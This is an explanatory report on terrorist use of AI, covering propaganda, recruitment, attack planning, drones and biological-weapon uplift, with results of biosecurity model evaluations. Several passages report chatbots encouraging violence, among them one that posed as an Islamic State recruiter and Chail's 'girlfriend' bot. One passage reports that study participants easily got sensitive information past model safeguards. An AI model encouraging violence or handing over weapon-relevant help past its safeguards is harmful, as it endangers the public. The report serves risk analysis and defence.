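David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has said attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term, because AI systems that defend a network on their own aren't yet mature enough to rely on. McCallum did not say which side was gaining more.

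## How are terrorists using AI now?

Terrorists and their supporters use AI mostly to make propaganda, and a few people planning violence have asked chatbots for help. In most of the public cases, they could probably have got the same help from a search engine or other people. McCallum gave no cases, numbers or outcomes when he said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI. Courts and police forces have published more detail, but only about a small number of cases.

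### The terrorist threat in 2026

When McCallum said an attack was "highly likely", he was repeating an official assessment more than five months old. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), based in MI5, sets Britain's terrorism threat level independently of ministers. On 30 April 2026 it raised the level from "substantial" to "severe", the second highest of five. "Severe" means an attack is highly likely, in this case within six months.

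The change came a day after a stabbing in Golders Green, a part of north London with a large Jewish community. The UK government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) attributes it both to the stabbing and to a threat that had been rising for some time, mainly from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in Britain. It also says that threats linked to foreign states were encouraging violence, including against Jews. It does not mention AI.

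ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), police guidance for businesses and the public, says that JTAC considers the available intelligence, terrorists' intentions and capability, and how soon they might act when setting the threat level. AI would mostly affect capability. The official reasons for the April increase were about how many people wanted to attack, so the higher threat level is not evidence that AI has made terrorists more dangerous.

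McCallum said the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where extreme hostility to immigration or to Muslims was "tipping into terrorist intent", Anadolu Agency reported. Even so, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) put the 2024 threat in Great Britain at roughly 75% Islamist and 25% extreme right-wing. Its author, Jonathan Hall, was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, whose job is to check how terrorism law works in practice. The right-wing share may have grown since 2024, but it would have to double to reach half.

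Extreme right-wing suspects tend to be young. McCallum said MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old, according to LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (2026). What MI5 learned helped another country prevent a lethal attack. In the quoted remarks, McCallum did not say that the child had used AI, although the headline mentions both.

He also described the July murder of Ann Widdecombe, a spokeswoman for the political party Reform UK, as part of a "concerning trend" of violence against political figures, religious groups and others. Prosecutors have charged the man accused of killing her with a separate terror plot against the party's leader, Nigel Farage.

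Many of today's attackers act alone. Hall counted 52 lone-actor attacks in Western countries in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Someone acting alone has no terrorist group to train them, check their plans and point out their mistakes. They have to find that help elsewhere, which is the main reason to think AI might matter to terrorism.

### Propaganda and translation

The best-documented use is propaganda. After Islamic State gunmen killed at least 144 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of the group released a news bulletin about the attack with an AI-generated presenter in a helmet and combat clothing. The bulletin was part of a series called News Harvest, and the US Department of Homeland Security later used it as an example of how extremists exploit AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

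In March 2025 an account that supported Islamic State published a video in which an AI-generated figure gave instructions for making a weapon, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The video is both propaganda and training material. AI was used to create the presenter, but nothing in CREST's description suggests that it was also used to produce the instructions.

AI also helps with routine work such as transcription and translation. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms find terrorist material, said it had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist sources. It also described an Islamic State supporter who claimed to have used AI to transcribe the group's Arabic propaganda, a first step towards translating it. It called this early experimentation.

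Islamic State could do all of this without AI a decade ago, when it published polished videos and magazines in several languages. But it then controlled territory and had skilled volunteers, including foreigners who could translate. It has since lost most of both, and AI lets a few sympathisers do some of the same work. So AI has probably increased the amount of propaganda and the number of languages it appears in. It is much less clear whether more people are persuaded as a result, since there was already far more propaganda online than any one recruit could watch.

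Supporters could also use AI to alter propaganda so that social media's automatic filters do not detect it. Hall (2025) considered this risk in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* and concluded that the existing offences would still apply, because getting past a filter does not change whether propaganda is illegal. He did not know whether anyone was likely to build a tool to do this.

Hall suspected that AI might eventually do most harm by spreading conspiracy theories, stories of grievance and hostility between religious or racial groups, rather than terrorist propaganda. Some of the resulting violence might be terrorism. He thought terrorism law had no role here, because the link between any one item and an eventual attack would be too indirect. That also makes the effect very hard to measure. It might appear in McCallum's rising category of cases, in which grievances about immigration turn into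 plans for violence, but other causes could easily explain that rise.

### Chatbots and recruitment

Hall sorted the possible terrorist uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) into seven kinds, and thought "chatbot radicalisation" was the hardest to deal with. Unlike propaganda, which is the same for everyone who sees it, a chatbot can answer a lonely person's doubts at any hour, and it may agree with whatever that person already believes.

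In January 2024 Hall described talking to a chatbot on the website Character.AI that posed as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. According to the John O'Groat Journal, he said in his 2025 report that terrorist chatbots already existed, "presented as fun and satirical models", and would promote terrorism if a user gave them the right prompts. Neither observation shows that anyone has become a terrorist because of such a chatbot.

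The closest British case happened before ChatGPT was released. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai about the plan, and it encouraged him. A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed*. Prosecutors charged him under the Treason Act rather than with a terrorism offence.

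Chail was mentally ill, and he had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he spoke to Sarai. So the chatbot didn't give him the idea. It may have made him more likely to go through with it, because a friend or relative who heard the plan would probably have tried to stop him or called the police.

In a more recent case, Mohamed Mohamoud, a 22-year-old security guard from Bristol, flew to Somalia in January 2025 to join the local branch of Islamic State. Prosecutors told a jury that he couldn't find a guide to take him to the group and that he used an AI chatbot to make contact, according to BBC News' *Man went to Somalia ‘in attempt to join Isis’*. On 18 August 2026, the jury convicted him of preparing acts of terrorism.

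Counter Terrorism Policing's account of his conviction, *Islamist terrorist convicted of travelling to Somalia to join Daesh* (2026), does not mention AI. It describes a Telegram conversation in which he asked for help to join the "Mujahedeen". This may be the exchange that the prosecutors described, since Telegram hosts automated accounts as well as human ones. If so, "used an AI chatbot" could mean that he asked a general-purpose model for help, or that he wrote to an automated account that a sympathiser of the group had set up. The second would be more worrying, because it would mean that recruiters were using AI to handle applicants.

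Either way, counter-terrorism operations stopped Mohamoud from reaching the group, according to BBC News' *UK Extremist convicted of preparing acts of terrorism*. The court heard that his interest in the group began with "extreme" videos on YouTube and TikTok, so a chatbot did not start it.

Muhammad Billal, a teenager from Nelson in Lancashire, started in a similar way. He told a probation officer that he first came across Islamic State songs on TikTok in 2023, and that the platform's algorithm then showed him more, according to the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Muhammad Billal Sentencing Remarks* (2026). He later joined an online group of about 25 extremists, who gave him access to thousands of documents, and he spent around five hours a day on them.

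The algorithms that choose what TikTok users see are also a kind of AI, though people who warn about terrorists "using AI" rarely mean them. In these two cases they seem to have mattered more than any chatbot. That supports Farah Pandith's complaint that McCallum spent too little time on social media algorithms. The word "exploit" also fits Billal's case awkwardly, because nobody had to exploit TikTok's algorithm for it to affect him this way.

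### Planning attacks

The two best-known cases of attackers asking AI for technical help are both American, and both date from 2025.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself and injured seven other people, none seriously. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information for the attack, and the sheriff said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided only information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. The FBI treated the explosion mainly as a suicide, so it may not count as a terrorist attack.

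On 17 May Guy Bartkus, 25, died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four others, and the FBI called it terrorism. Federal investigators said records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had asked about explosives. They also accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying chemicals and staying at Bartkus's home for about two weeks. Park died in custody that June, before he was tried.

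Livelsberger had years of military training and Bartkus allegedly had an accomplice, Park, so it is hard to say that either man depended on AI. AI is somewhat more likely to have mattered in Palm Springs, because Bartkus had no known professional training. But if the accusations against Park are true, he provided things a chatbot can't, such as materials and physical help.

Hall's report, published in July 2025, described the threat from generative AI as "purely theoretical" without more evidence of terrorists using it in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. The report predates most of this evidence. Hall normally gives the Home Secretary a draft to check each November, so he had probably formed this view before either American attack. "Theoretical" is now out of date, but his point that there was little evidence of an effect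 still holds.

For comparison, British court records from 2026 show how people prepare attacks with no known use of AI. Billal used web searches and online maps to look for targets, and he tried to buy a gun illegally. He then cancelled the order and decided to join Islamic State in Somalia instead. People he met online questioned him about his background, advised him on the journey and paid for his visa. Officers stopped him at Manchester Airport in November 2024.

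In the second case, the men did their reconnaissance mostly on foot and by car. In August 2025 Mohammed Asim Bashir drove a friend, Jihad Al-Shamie, to the Defence Academy at Shrivenham, a military college near Swindon. They stayed for no more than 15 minutes, and Al-Shamie made notes on the entrance. Seven weeks later Al-Shamie attacked a synagogue in Manchester, and he and two other people died. Police found no evidence that Bashir took part in the attack. The judge gave Bashir a life sentence for the Shrivenham plan, with a minimum of 16 years and 135 days, according to the Crown Court at Manchester's *Rex v Mohammed Asim Bashir Sentencing Remarks* (2026).

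Neither judge mentioned AI, but the men may still have used it. Bashir wiped one phone and sold another, and a judge has no reason to mention every app on a defendant's device. But the judge who sentenced Billal went through his searches almost day by day, and a conversation with a chatbot about targets would have been strong evidence against him.

In both cases the men lacked weapons more than information, so a chatbot that improved their reconnaissance would have helped with the part of the plot they already found easy. Billal said he had not chosen a final target because he was waiting for the gun. The judge found that the Shrivenham plan was far advanced and lacked only weapons.

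The criminal law already covers most of what a terrorist might do with a chatbot. Someone who intends to commit an attack and asks a model to help plan it is preparing for terrorism, just as if they had used a library. Hall thought that someone who obtained attack instructions from a model could also be guilty of possessing information useful to a terrorist. He found a gap in the offence of receiving terrorist training, which depends on a person providing the training and so does not cover someone who trains himself with an ordinary chatbot.

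The gap is small in practice, because anyone training for an attack is probably also preparing one. It could matter if the police caught someone early and could prove the training but not its purpose.

### Could they have done it without AI?

People who think AI makes little difference point out that search engines gave would-be attackers plenty of information long before chatbots existed. Islamic State also publishes its own advice on attacks, and Billal read four issues of its magazine on his phone. On this view, AI saves an attacker some time, but that matters little to someone who has plenty of it. Billal spent about eight months preparing for an attack in Britain.

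Others expect AI to matter most to people who are isolated and unskilled. Someone using a search engine still has to judge which pages are right, fit the information together and work out what has gone wrong. A chatbot can do some of this, and it can explain a difficult text in simple language or in the user's first language. Billal had moved to Britain at about 13 with limited English, failed most of his school exams and had few or no close friends. A person like him would gain more from such help than a special forces soldier would.

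Isolated people also take a risk when they ask strangers for advice, because a stranger may report them or be an undercover officer. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk but leaves a written record. In both American cases, investigators learned about the use of AI from such records, but only after the attack. AI companies can look for dangerous conversations as they happen, but not when people run open-weight models themselves.

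So far the public evidence fits the first view better. If AI were helping unskilled people a lot, they would probably attempt more complicated attacks. But the Golders Green attacker used a blade, and the judge in Bashir's case said Al-Shamie attacked the synagogue with handheld weapons and a dummy suicide vest. These attacks are simple enough to carry out without AI, which also makes them hard to prevent.

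I would not put much weight on that for the future, however, because court cases lag behind the technology.

Billal's offences date from 2024 and Bashir's from August 2025, so the 2026 trials show how people used models from one or two years earlier. Today's models are much more capable, but evidence of any effect on current plots may not be heard in court until 2027 or 2028.

The number of serious plots is also small. McCallum said in his 2025 speech that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, about three a year. Even if AI had made a real difference to one or two of them, the effect would be hard to see in the yearly totals.

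AI companies could supply some of the missing information about how terrorists use AI, because they see requests from people unknown to the police. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse reports from 2024 and 2025 dealt mainly with influence operations, fraud and hacking. Companies also struggle to tell a terrorist from a novelist, a student or someone frightened by the news.

AI could make more of a difference with weapons that people make instead of buy, since making them takes knowledge as well as materials. The Palm Springs bombing is the closest public example. McCallum is much more worried about biological weapons for the same reason.

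### Drones

McCallum also mentioned "AI-enabled drones", which would use AI in the weapon itself rather than in planning. Terrorists have used ordinary drones for years. Islamic State flew them in Iraq and Syria about a decade ago, with a person steering each one by radio.

In at least one serious British case, a jury in 2023 convicted Mohamad Al Bared, a 26-year-old engineering student from Coventry, of building a drone for Islamic State. Tech Newsday's *PhD student convicted of building deadly drone for ISIS* reports that he designed and 3D-printed it himself, but does not mention any AI guidance. He already had a degree in mechanical engineering, so his case does not show technology making an unskilled person dangerous.

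Many consumer drones can hover steadily or fly home without help from the pilot. This automation makes them easy to fly, but it usually relies on satellite positioning and fixed rules. An AI-guided drone can navigate by camera instead, and may need no pilot for part of the flight. Russia and Ukraine have both used such drones in their war.

AI guidance would matter most at well-defended places, where guards can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Jamming is less effective if the drone doesn't need the link. At an undefended public event, an ordinary drone would be nearly as dangerous as an AI-guided one. Lone attackers mostly choose undefended targets, so ordinary drones are probably the larger terrorist threat for now. AI guidance may matter more to hostile states that want to attack military sites.

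Hall's argument for tighter control of drones does not rely on AI. He wants better compliance with existing rules and more openness about who owns drones and how they use them, though he recognises that this conflicts with the government's hope that drones will bring economic growth. Ownership rules would help the police trace a drone bought in a shop, but would be much less useful against one built at home, as Al Bared's was.

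## Could AI help terrorists make a biological weapon?

A biological weapon harms people, animals or crops with an organism, such as a virus, or with a poison that an organism makes. AI could probably help someone make one, but it would be most useful to people who already have scientific training, which few terrorists have. An untrained person would still face several barriers that advice alone doesn't remove. Experts disagree about how high these barriers are and how long they will last. Very few groups have seriously tried to make a biological weapon, so past attempts provide little evidence either way.

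One reason for concern is that medicine and weapons draw on the same knowledge. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that the AI tools now speeding up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make a biological weapon. If that is right, more people could try to make one, with a better chance of success.

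### A chain of barriers

An attacker needs information about what to do and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Without that skill, someone can read a whole manual and still get the work wrong. The attacker also needs materials and equipment, and has to produce enough of the weapon without ruining it or falling ill, then deliver it to the victims in a form that still works. Failing at any of these steps usually makes the whole attack fail.

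AI is most obviously useful for providing information. It can help somewhat with production and delivery, because both involve problems a good adviser might solve. It helps much less with materials and equipment, which someone has to buy, steal or build. The most disputed question is how much it can help with tacit knowledge.

The made-up figures below show why it matters which barrier AI lowers. They give a terrorist group's chance of getting past each barrier once it has got past the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

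| Barrier | Without AI | AI supplies all missing information | AI greatly improves practical skill | AI helps somewhat with three barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Tacit knowledge | 5% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Materials and equipment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Production | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Delivery | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Whole attempt | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.25% (1 in 400) | 2% (1 in 50) | 0.9% (about 1 in 110) |

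Perfect information barely raises this group's chance of success, because the group already had most of the information it needed but lacked the skill to use it. Better skill makes success ten times as likely, though 49 in 50 attempts still fail. If the group had no way to deliver the weapon, its chance of success would be zero in every column.

In the last column, AI makes three of the group's problems somewhat easier without solving any of them, and the gains multiply to make success four and a half times as likely. Someone who examined each problem separately might conclude that AI hardly mattered.

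The number of attempts also matters. If five groups each had a 1 in 500 chance of success, the risk of at least one succeeding would be about 1%. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, it would be nearly 10%. A security service that has to plan for the whole country could reasonably worry about that increase, even though each group would still be very likely to fail.

Real groups can also try a step again when it goes wrong. A step that works one time in twenty has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. AI could make repeated tries more productive by suggesting what went wrong, but each try takes time and money and gives the police another chance to notice. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that AI may well help weapons programmes with design, but that nobody can avoid repeated testing in the real world. It also argues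 that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do.

### How much protection does inexperience give?

People who doubt that AI will help terrorists much usually argue that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. A chatbot can explain how to do something, but it can't give a person manual skill or the experience to notice that a result looks odd.

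*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors, 2026) argues that this reassurance is too strong. All seven work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent man-made pandemics. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean everything from handling simple laboratory equipment to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They think the simple skills are fairly easy to learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some of them still at school, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, which often takes years of practice and good mentors to overcome.

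The distinction is useful, but the figures on graduates are weaker evidence than they seem. Most graduates learned in a teaching laboratory, with working equipment and someone nearby to correct them, and a terrorist working in secret would have neither. Still, the figures show that many people have basic skills, so a plot would not necessarily depend on a complete beginner learning alone.

The disagreement is then about whether a biological attack needs expert judgement or only basic competence. Jia and colleagues believe that basic competence is enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. But "misuse" covers both small attacks and ones that kill thousands, and basic competence may be enough only for the small ones. McCallum's phrase "change the stakes" suggests he had the larger kind in mind.

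AI also affects some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Researchers distinguish between physical skill, judgement that experts could put into words but rarely do, and knowledge held by a team whose members are used to working together. A language model is well suited to the second kind, because it roughly puts such judgement into words when it answers a beginner's questions. It can't practise a physical skill on someone's behalf, and it is a poor substitute for a team. So AI may weaken the part of the barrier that SecureBio's scientists consider strongest, but people would still have to learn the easier manual skills themselves.

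### Chatbots and design tools

AI could raise the biological threat in two main ways. A general chatbot could help unskilled people do what specialists can already do. A biological design tool, a model trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, could help specialists do what nobody can do yet.

McCallum's remarks touched on both design tools and chatbots. The "new" bioweapons he mentioned would more likely come from a design tool, while his "low sophistication actors" would be more likely to use a chatbot.

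CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, made the same distinction in an analysis of the tools available in autumn 2023. It argued that AI could give unskilled people access to pathogens that already exist, but that trained scientists don't need AI to produce those. A design tool could instead help scientists make something more severe or more targeted, and could reduce their laboratory work by picking out the most promising candidates.

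More than 50 experts discussed both possibilities in Washington in June 2025, at an event held by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some stressed that general models could lower the barriers to knowledge, planning and problem-solving. Others were more concerned that specialised tools would "raise the ceiling" for sophisticated groups. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and helped to pay for the report, but the report also includes the views of participants who thought biology would remain hard because experiments vary and good data is scarce.

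The two routes are becoming harder to separate. General models can increasingly operate other software, so a person who couldn't use a design tool directly might ask a chatbot to run it. The federation's experts gave this kind of chaining as a reason to evaluate whole systems, since testing one model at a time may miss what several can do together. The user would still have only a design and would still face the later barriers.

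Design tools have advanced since CSET wrote. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists recently showed AI can be used to produce new viruses, and argues that there is still time to build several layers of defence. A new virus isn't necessarily dangerous, since most viruses do not infect people. But the work is evidence that AI designs can be made into real viruses, at least by trained scientists in a proper laboratory.

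Most evidence on the chatbot route is about planning. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a frontier model. This result applies mainly to the first barrier in the invented example, and someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

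The research also goes out of date quickly. One participant in the Washington discussion pointed out that studies shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists warned against being too confident either that a model's impressive answers will translate into ability in a laboratory or that the barriers that stop people today will last.

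### Who is the nearer concern?

In a Guardian explainer published the day after McCallum's speech, science editor Ian Sample asked experts how real the danger was. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who studies biological threats, said well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. In their hands, she said, AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". As Constantin reported, she said information was only one part of the problem, and know-how, materials, equipment and delivery were still big barriers.

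McCallum focused more on terrorists and people with little skill. This may be partly because of his job at MI5, since a foreign government's secret weapons laboratory would be more a matter for MI6.

They could both be right, because what AI adds can be measured as a multiple of the original chance of success or as a gain in percentage points. In the invented example, a large improvement in skill made the terrorists ten times as likely to succeed but raised their chance by less than two percentage points. A hypothetical state programme might have all the information it needs and a 90% chance of getting past each of the other barriers except skill. If AI raised its chance on skill from 50% to 75%, its overall chance would rise from about 36% to 55%, which is only one and a half times as high but a gain of 18 points. AI might therefore multiply an unskilled group's chance of success by more,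 yet add more to the total danger by helping a skilled one.

But a state has territory and a population that its enemies can retaliate against, which gives it reasons not to use a biological weapon. A terrorist group may lack those reasons, so capability alone doesn't show which is more likely to attack.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, took a view close to Lentzos's in *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, a Cipher Brief interview from about late 2024. He was more concerned that a government with a secret weapons programme could combine AI with scientists it already employed than that AI would suddenly let someone without training create a catastrophic pathogen. He said the latter was "perhaps in the future", because a person still needed laboratory skills. Hundreds of thousands of people around the world have advanced training in the field.

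Inglesby also said that a government might let a proxy group use a biological weapon it had made, though he knew of no evidence that any had done so. Russia and Iran already hire criminals for sabotage and other attacks in Britain, but giving them a biological weapon would be a far greater step, because an infection could spread back to the country that supplied it.

He also saw a danger in well-meaning research. A scientist might use AI to predict what a future pandemic virus could look like, then make the virus to test the prediction. That would put a dangerous virus in a laboratory, from which it could escape.

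Inglesby said that the models of the time did not yet appear able to design the things that worried experts most. That judgement needs updating, because design tools have improved a good deal since. He also expected that robotic laboratories, which run experiments for customers over the internet, would eventually need fewer people, but he thought they weren't yet good enough for the most worrying work. If they became good enough, an attacker would need less skill, and the strongest argument against the chatbot route would weaken.

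Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University in the United States, takes a position between alarm and dismissal. The summary of his interview in *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026) describes a danger that is real but would not end civilisation, and a safety debate that is largely "aimed at the wrong targets". This is probably a better approach than arguing over whether AI will cause the worst imaginable pandemic, because a much smaller outbreak would still be a disaster.

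There is some recent evidence about who asks for this sort of help. On 10 September 2026, about a month before McCallum's speech, Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research involving Claude. Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists and that Anthropic blocked the conversations.

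That fits Lentzos's account better than it fits a fear of untrained terrorists. But five cases from one company are a small sample, and a search for advanced biology will mostly find people who already know some biology. The users' intentions are also hard to judge. Someone who hides which country he is in may be concealing a weapons programme, or may live somewhere Anthropic doesn't serve. Asking for help with dangerous research is not the same as making a weapon, so the cases do not contradict McCallum's statement that the misuse he feared had not happened.

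### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best historical test of what a determined group can do. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a catastrophic war. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth run to hundreds of millions of dollars. It owned land and laboratories, and some of its members had scientific degrees. Its beliefs also removed a restraint on most terrorists, many of whom want the support of people a pandemic would kill.

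Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to attack people with biological weapons. Investigators know of no deaths from these attempts. After one release in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained of a smell, and scientists who later studied the samples found the organism was a harmless variety.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for a 2011 study. They judged the biological programme a failure and found that the cult had trouble both making the weapons and spreading them. The cult's structure made this worse, because Asahara's closest followers ran the work in secret, which limited how many people could contribute or point out mistakes.

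A modern AI model would probably have helped with some of this. Aum already had money, space, equipment and trained people, so bad judgement was a major reason it failed. A model with broad scientific knowledge might have helped Aum's scientists realise sooner that their work had failed, and perhaps why. It could also have advised them without their having to let anyone else in on the secret. This is close to what Lentzos means by amplifying existing expertise.

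AI would have helped less with the cult's management problems. A leader who chooses people for their loyalty and expects results on his own timetable may not want to hear from a chatbot that the project isn't working. The members would still have had to do the physical work and test the results. If they had used a commercial model, the company that made it would also have had a record of their use. That record might have mattered a great deal, because the Japanese police were slow to investigate the cult even after people became suspicious of it.

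Aum's failure is therefore only partly reassuring. Money, degrees and several years of effort were not enough, but a similar group might not fail today, because AI might supply some of what Aum lacked. Aum's failure is also little guide to what an isolated person with a chatbot could do, since that person would have the chatbot's advice but none of Aum's advantages.

A later case suggests that expertise matters, because one trained scientist with access to the right laboratory may have done what a wealthy cult could not. In 2001 someone posted deadly bacteria to politicians and news organisations in the United States, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists have questioned how far the laboratory evidence supports the FBI's conclusion.

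Aum had far more success with chemical weapons. It used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. The next year it used sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and leaving thousands more needing treatment. Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in Qatar on 5 December 2026 that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*, citing Reuters.

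Aum's record suggests that a chemical attack is more likely to work than a biological one. McCallum may still have had good reason to single out biology, because a nerve agent harms people near the release point, while an infectious disease can spread to people far away, including in other countries.

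## What do tests of AI models show about biological risk?

The best AI models now beat most specialists on written questions about practical biology, and untrained people score much higher with their help. The gains in laboratory work have been far smaller. In the only large trial, run in summer 2025, beginners with AI finished a demanding set of tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. But the models in that trial are now more than a year old, and a later study of the participants' records found that the models' bad advice probably caused some of the failures.

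### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is a written exam, in which researchers put the same questions to a model and to human experts and compare the scores. They can repeat the exam whenever a company releases a new model, so exam results are usually the most up to date. But an exam measures only how well a model answers questions, not what a person could do with its help.

In an uplift trial, researchers test whether AI helps people do a task. They give two groups the same task, letting one use AI and limiting the other to the internet. In a written trial, participants might answer questions or write a plan for experts to grade. In a laboratory trial, they do the experiment and staff check what they have made.

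A laboratory trial is the closest test of McCallum's worry about people with little skill, but it takes months and has to use harmless materials. It also mostly measures how well ordinary volunteers do on average, while a security service has to worry about the rare person who is unusually able or determined.

Companies also ask trained scientists to work on a hard problem with a new model, and have other experts grade the results. These exercises are a better guide to what a state or a well-funded group could gain from AI.

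None of these tests measures the chance of an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far the tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years.

The first well-known trials found little evidence that AI models helped. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans written by teams with a language model and those written by teams with only the internet. The same month OpenAI reported that 100 biologists and biology students gave slightly better answers when they used GPT-4, but the gains were too small to rule out chance.

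### Exams that models now win

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university ran the original study (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). In April 2025 they reported that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities (cited in Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

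That model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44%, while the virologists averaged about 22%. Both scores were low partly because of the marking. Each question has several statements, and a person or model must pick out all the correct ones to get the mark, with no credit for finding only some of them. The result shows that the model did better than the experts on a hard exam, but not that its advice was reliable.

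Newer models do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a related exam on organisms that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Beam, which was tested in November, scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, while human experts scored 31%. But the report's results on the Virology Capabilities Test itself leave out 172 of the 279 questions because they include images. In a laboratory, much of the evidence that something has gone wrong is visual, so a text-only score could overstate a model's ability.

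The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models first passed that score in early 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which works out to about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, they scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. Models did not beat the experts on questions with photographs until mid-2025.

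AISI wrote its questions privately, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers from the internet. But outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good.

The general trend in test results since 2024 is clear enough that "models know less than specialists" is no longer a good reason to dismiss McCallum's warning. But models don't outscore experts on every test. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%.

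### What beginners gain on paper

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or the AI company Scale AI, tested whether this knowledge helps people who lack it. They gave 57 beginners in biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken without AI.

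The comparison with the experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Also, only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice tests. These ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and they switched between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each.

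The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. People sometimes failed to get the best answer out of a model, or got it but chose a different one. This suggests that beginners could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In a written test, unlike in other settings, a person can copy an AI model's answers. If a model scores 60% on an exam, someone who copies everything it produces will also score 60%, even if they understand none of it. A model that is good at an exam is therefore almost guaranteed to raise people's scores on it substantially.

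Writing a plan for an experiment is a harder test than answering questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a demanding virology procedure. The odds that a plan was feasible were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those with only the internet. The success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. AISI checked its grading by having some of the AI-written plans tried in a laboratory.

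AI also helped trained scientists write better plans in a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

### The laboratory trial

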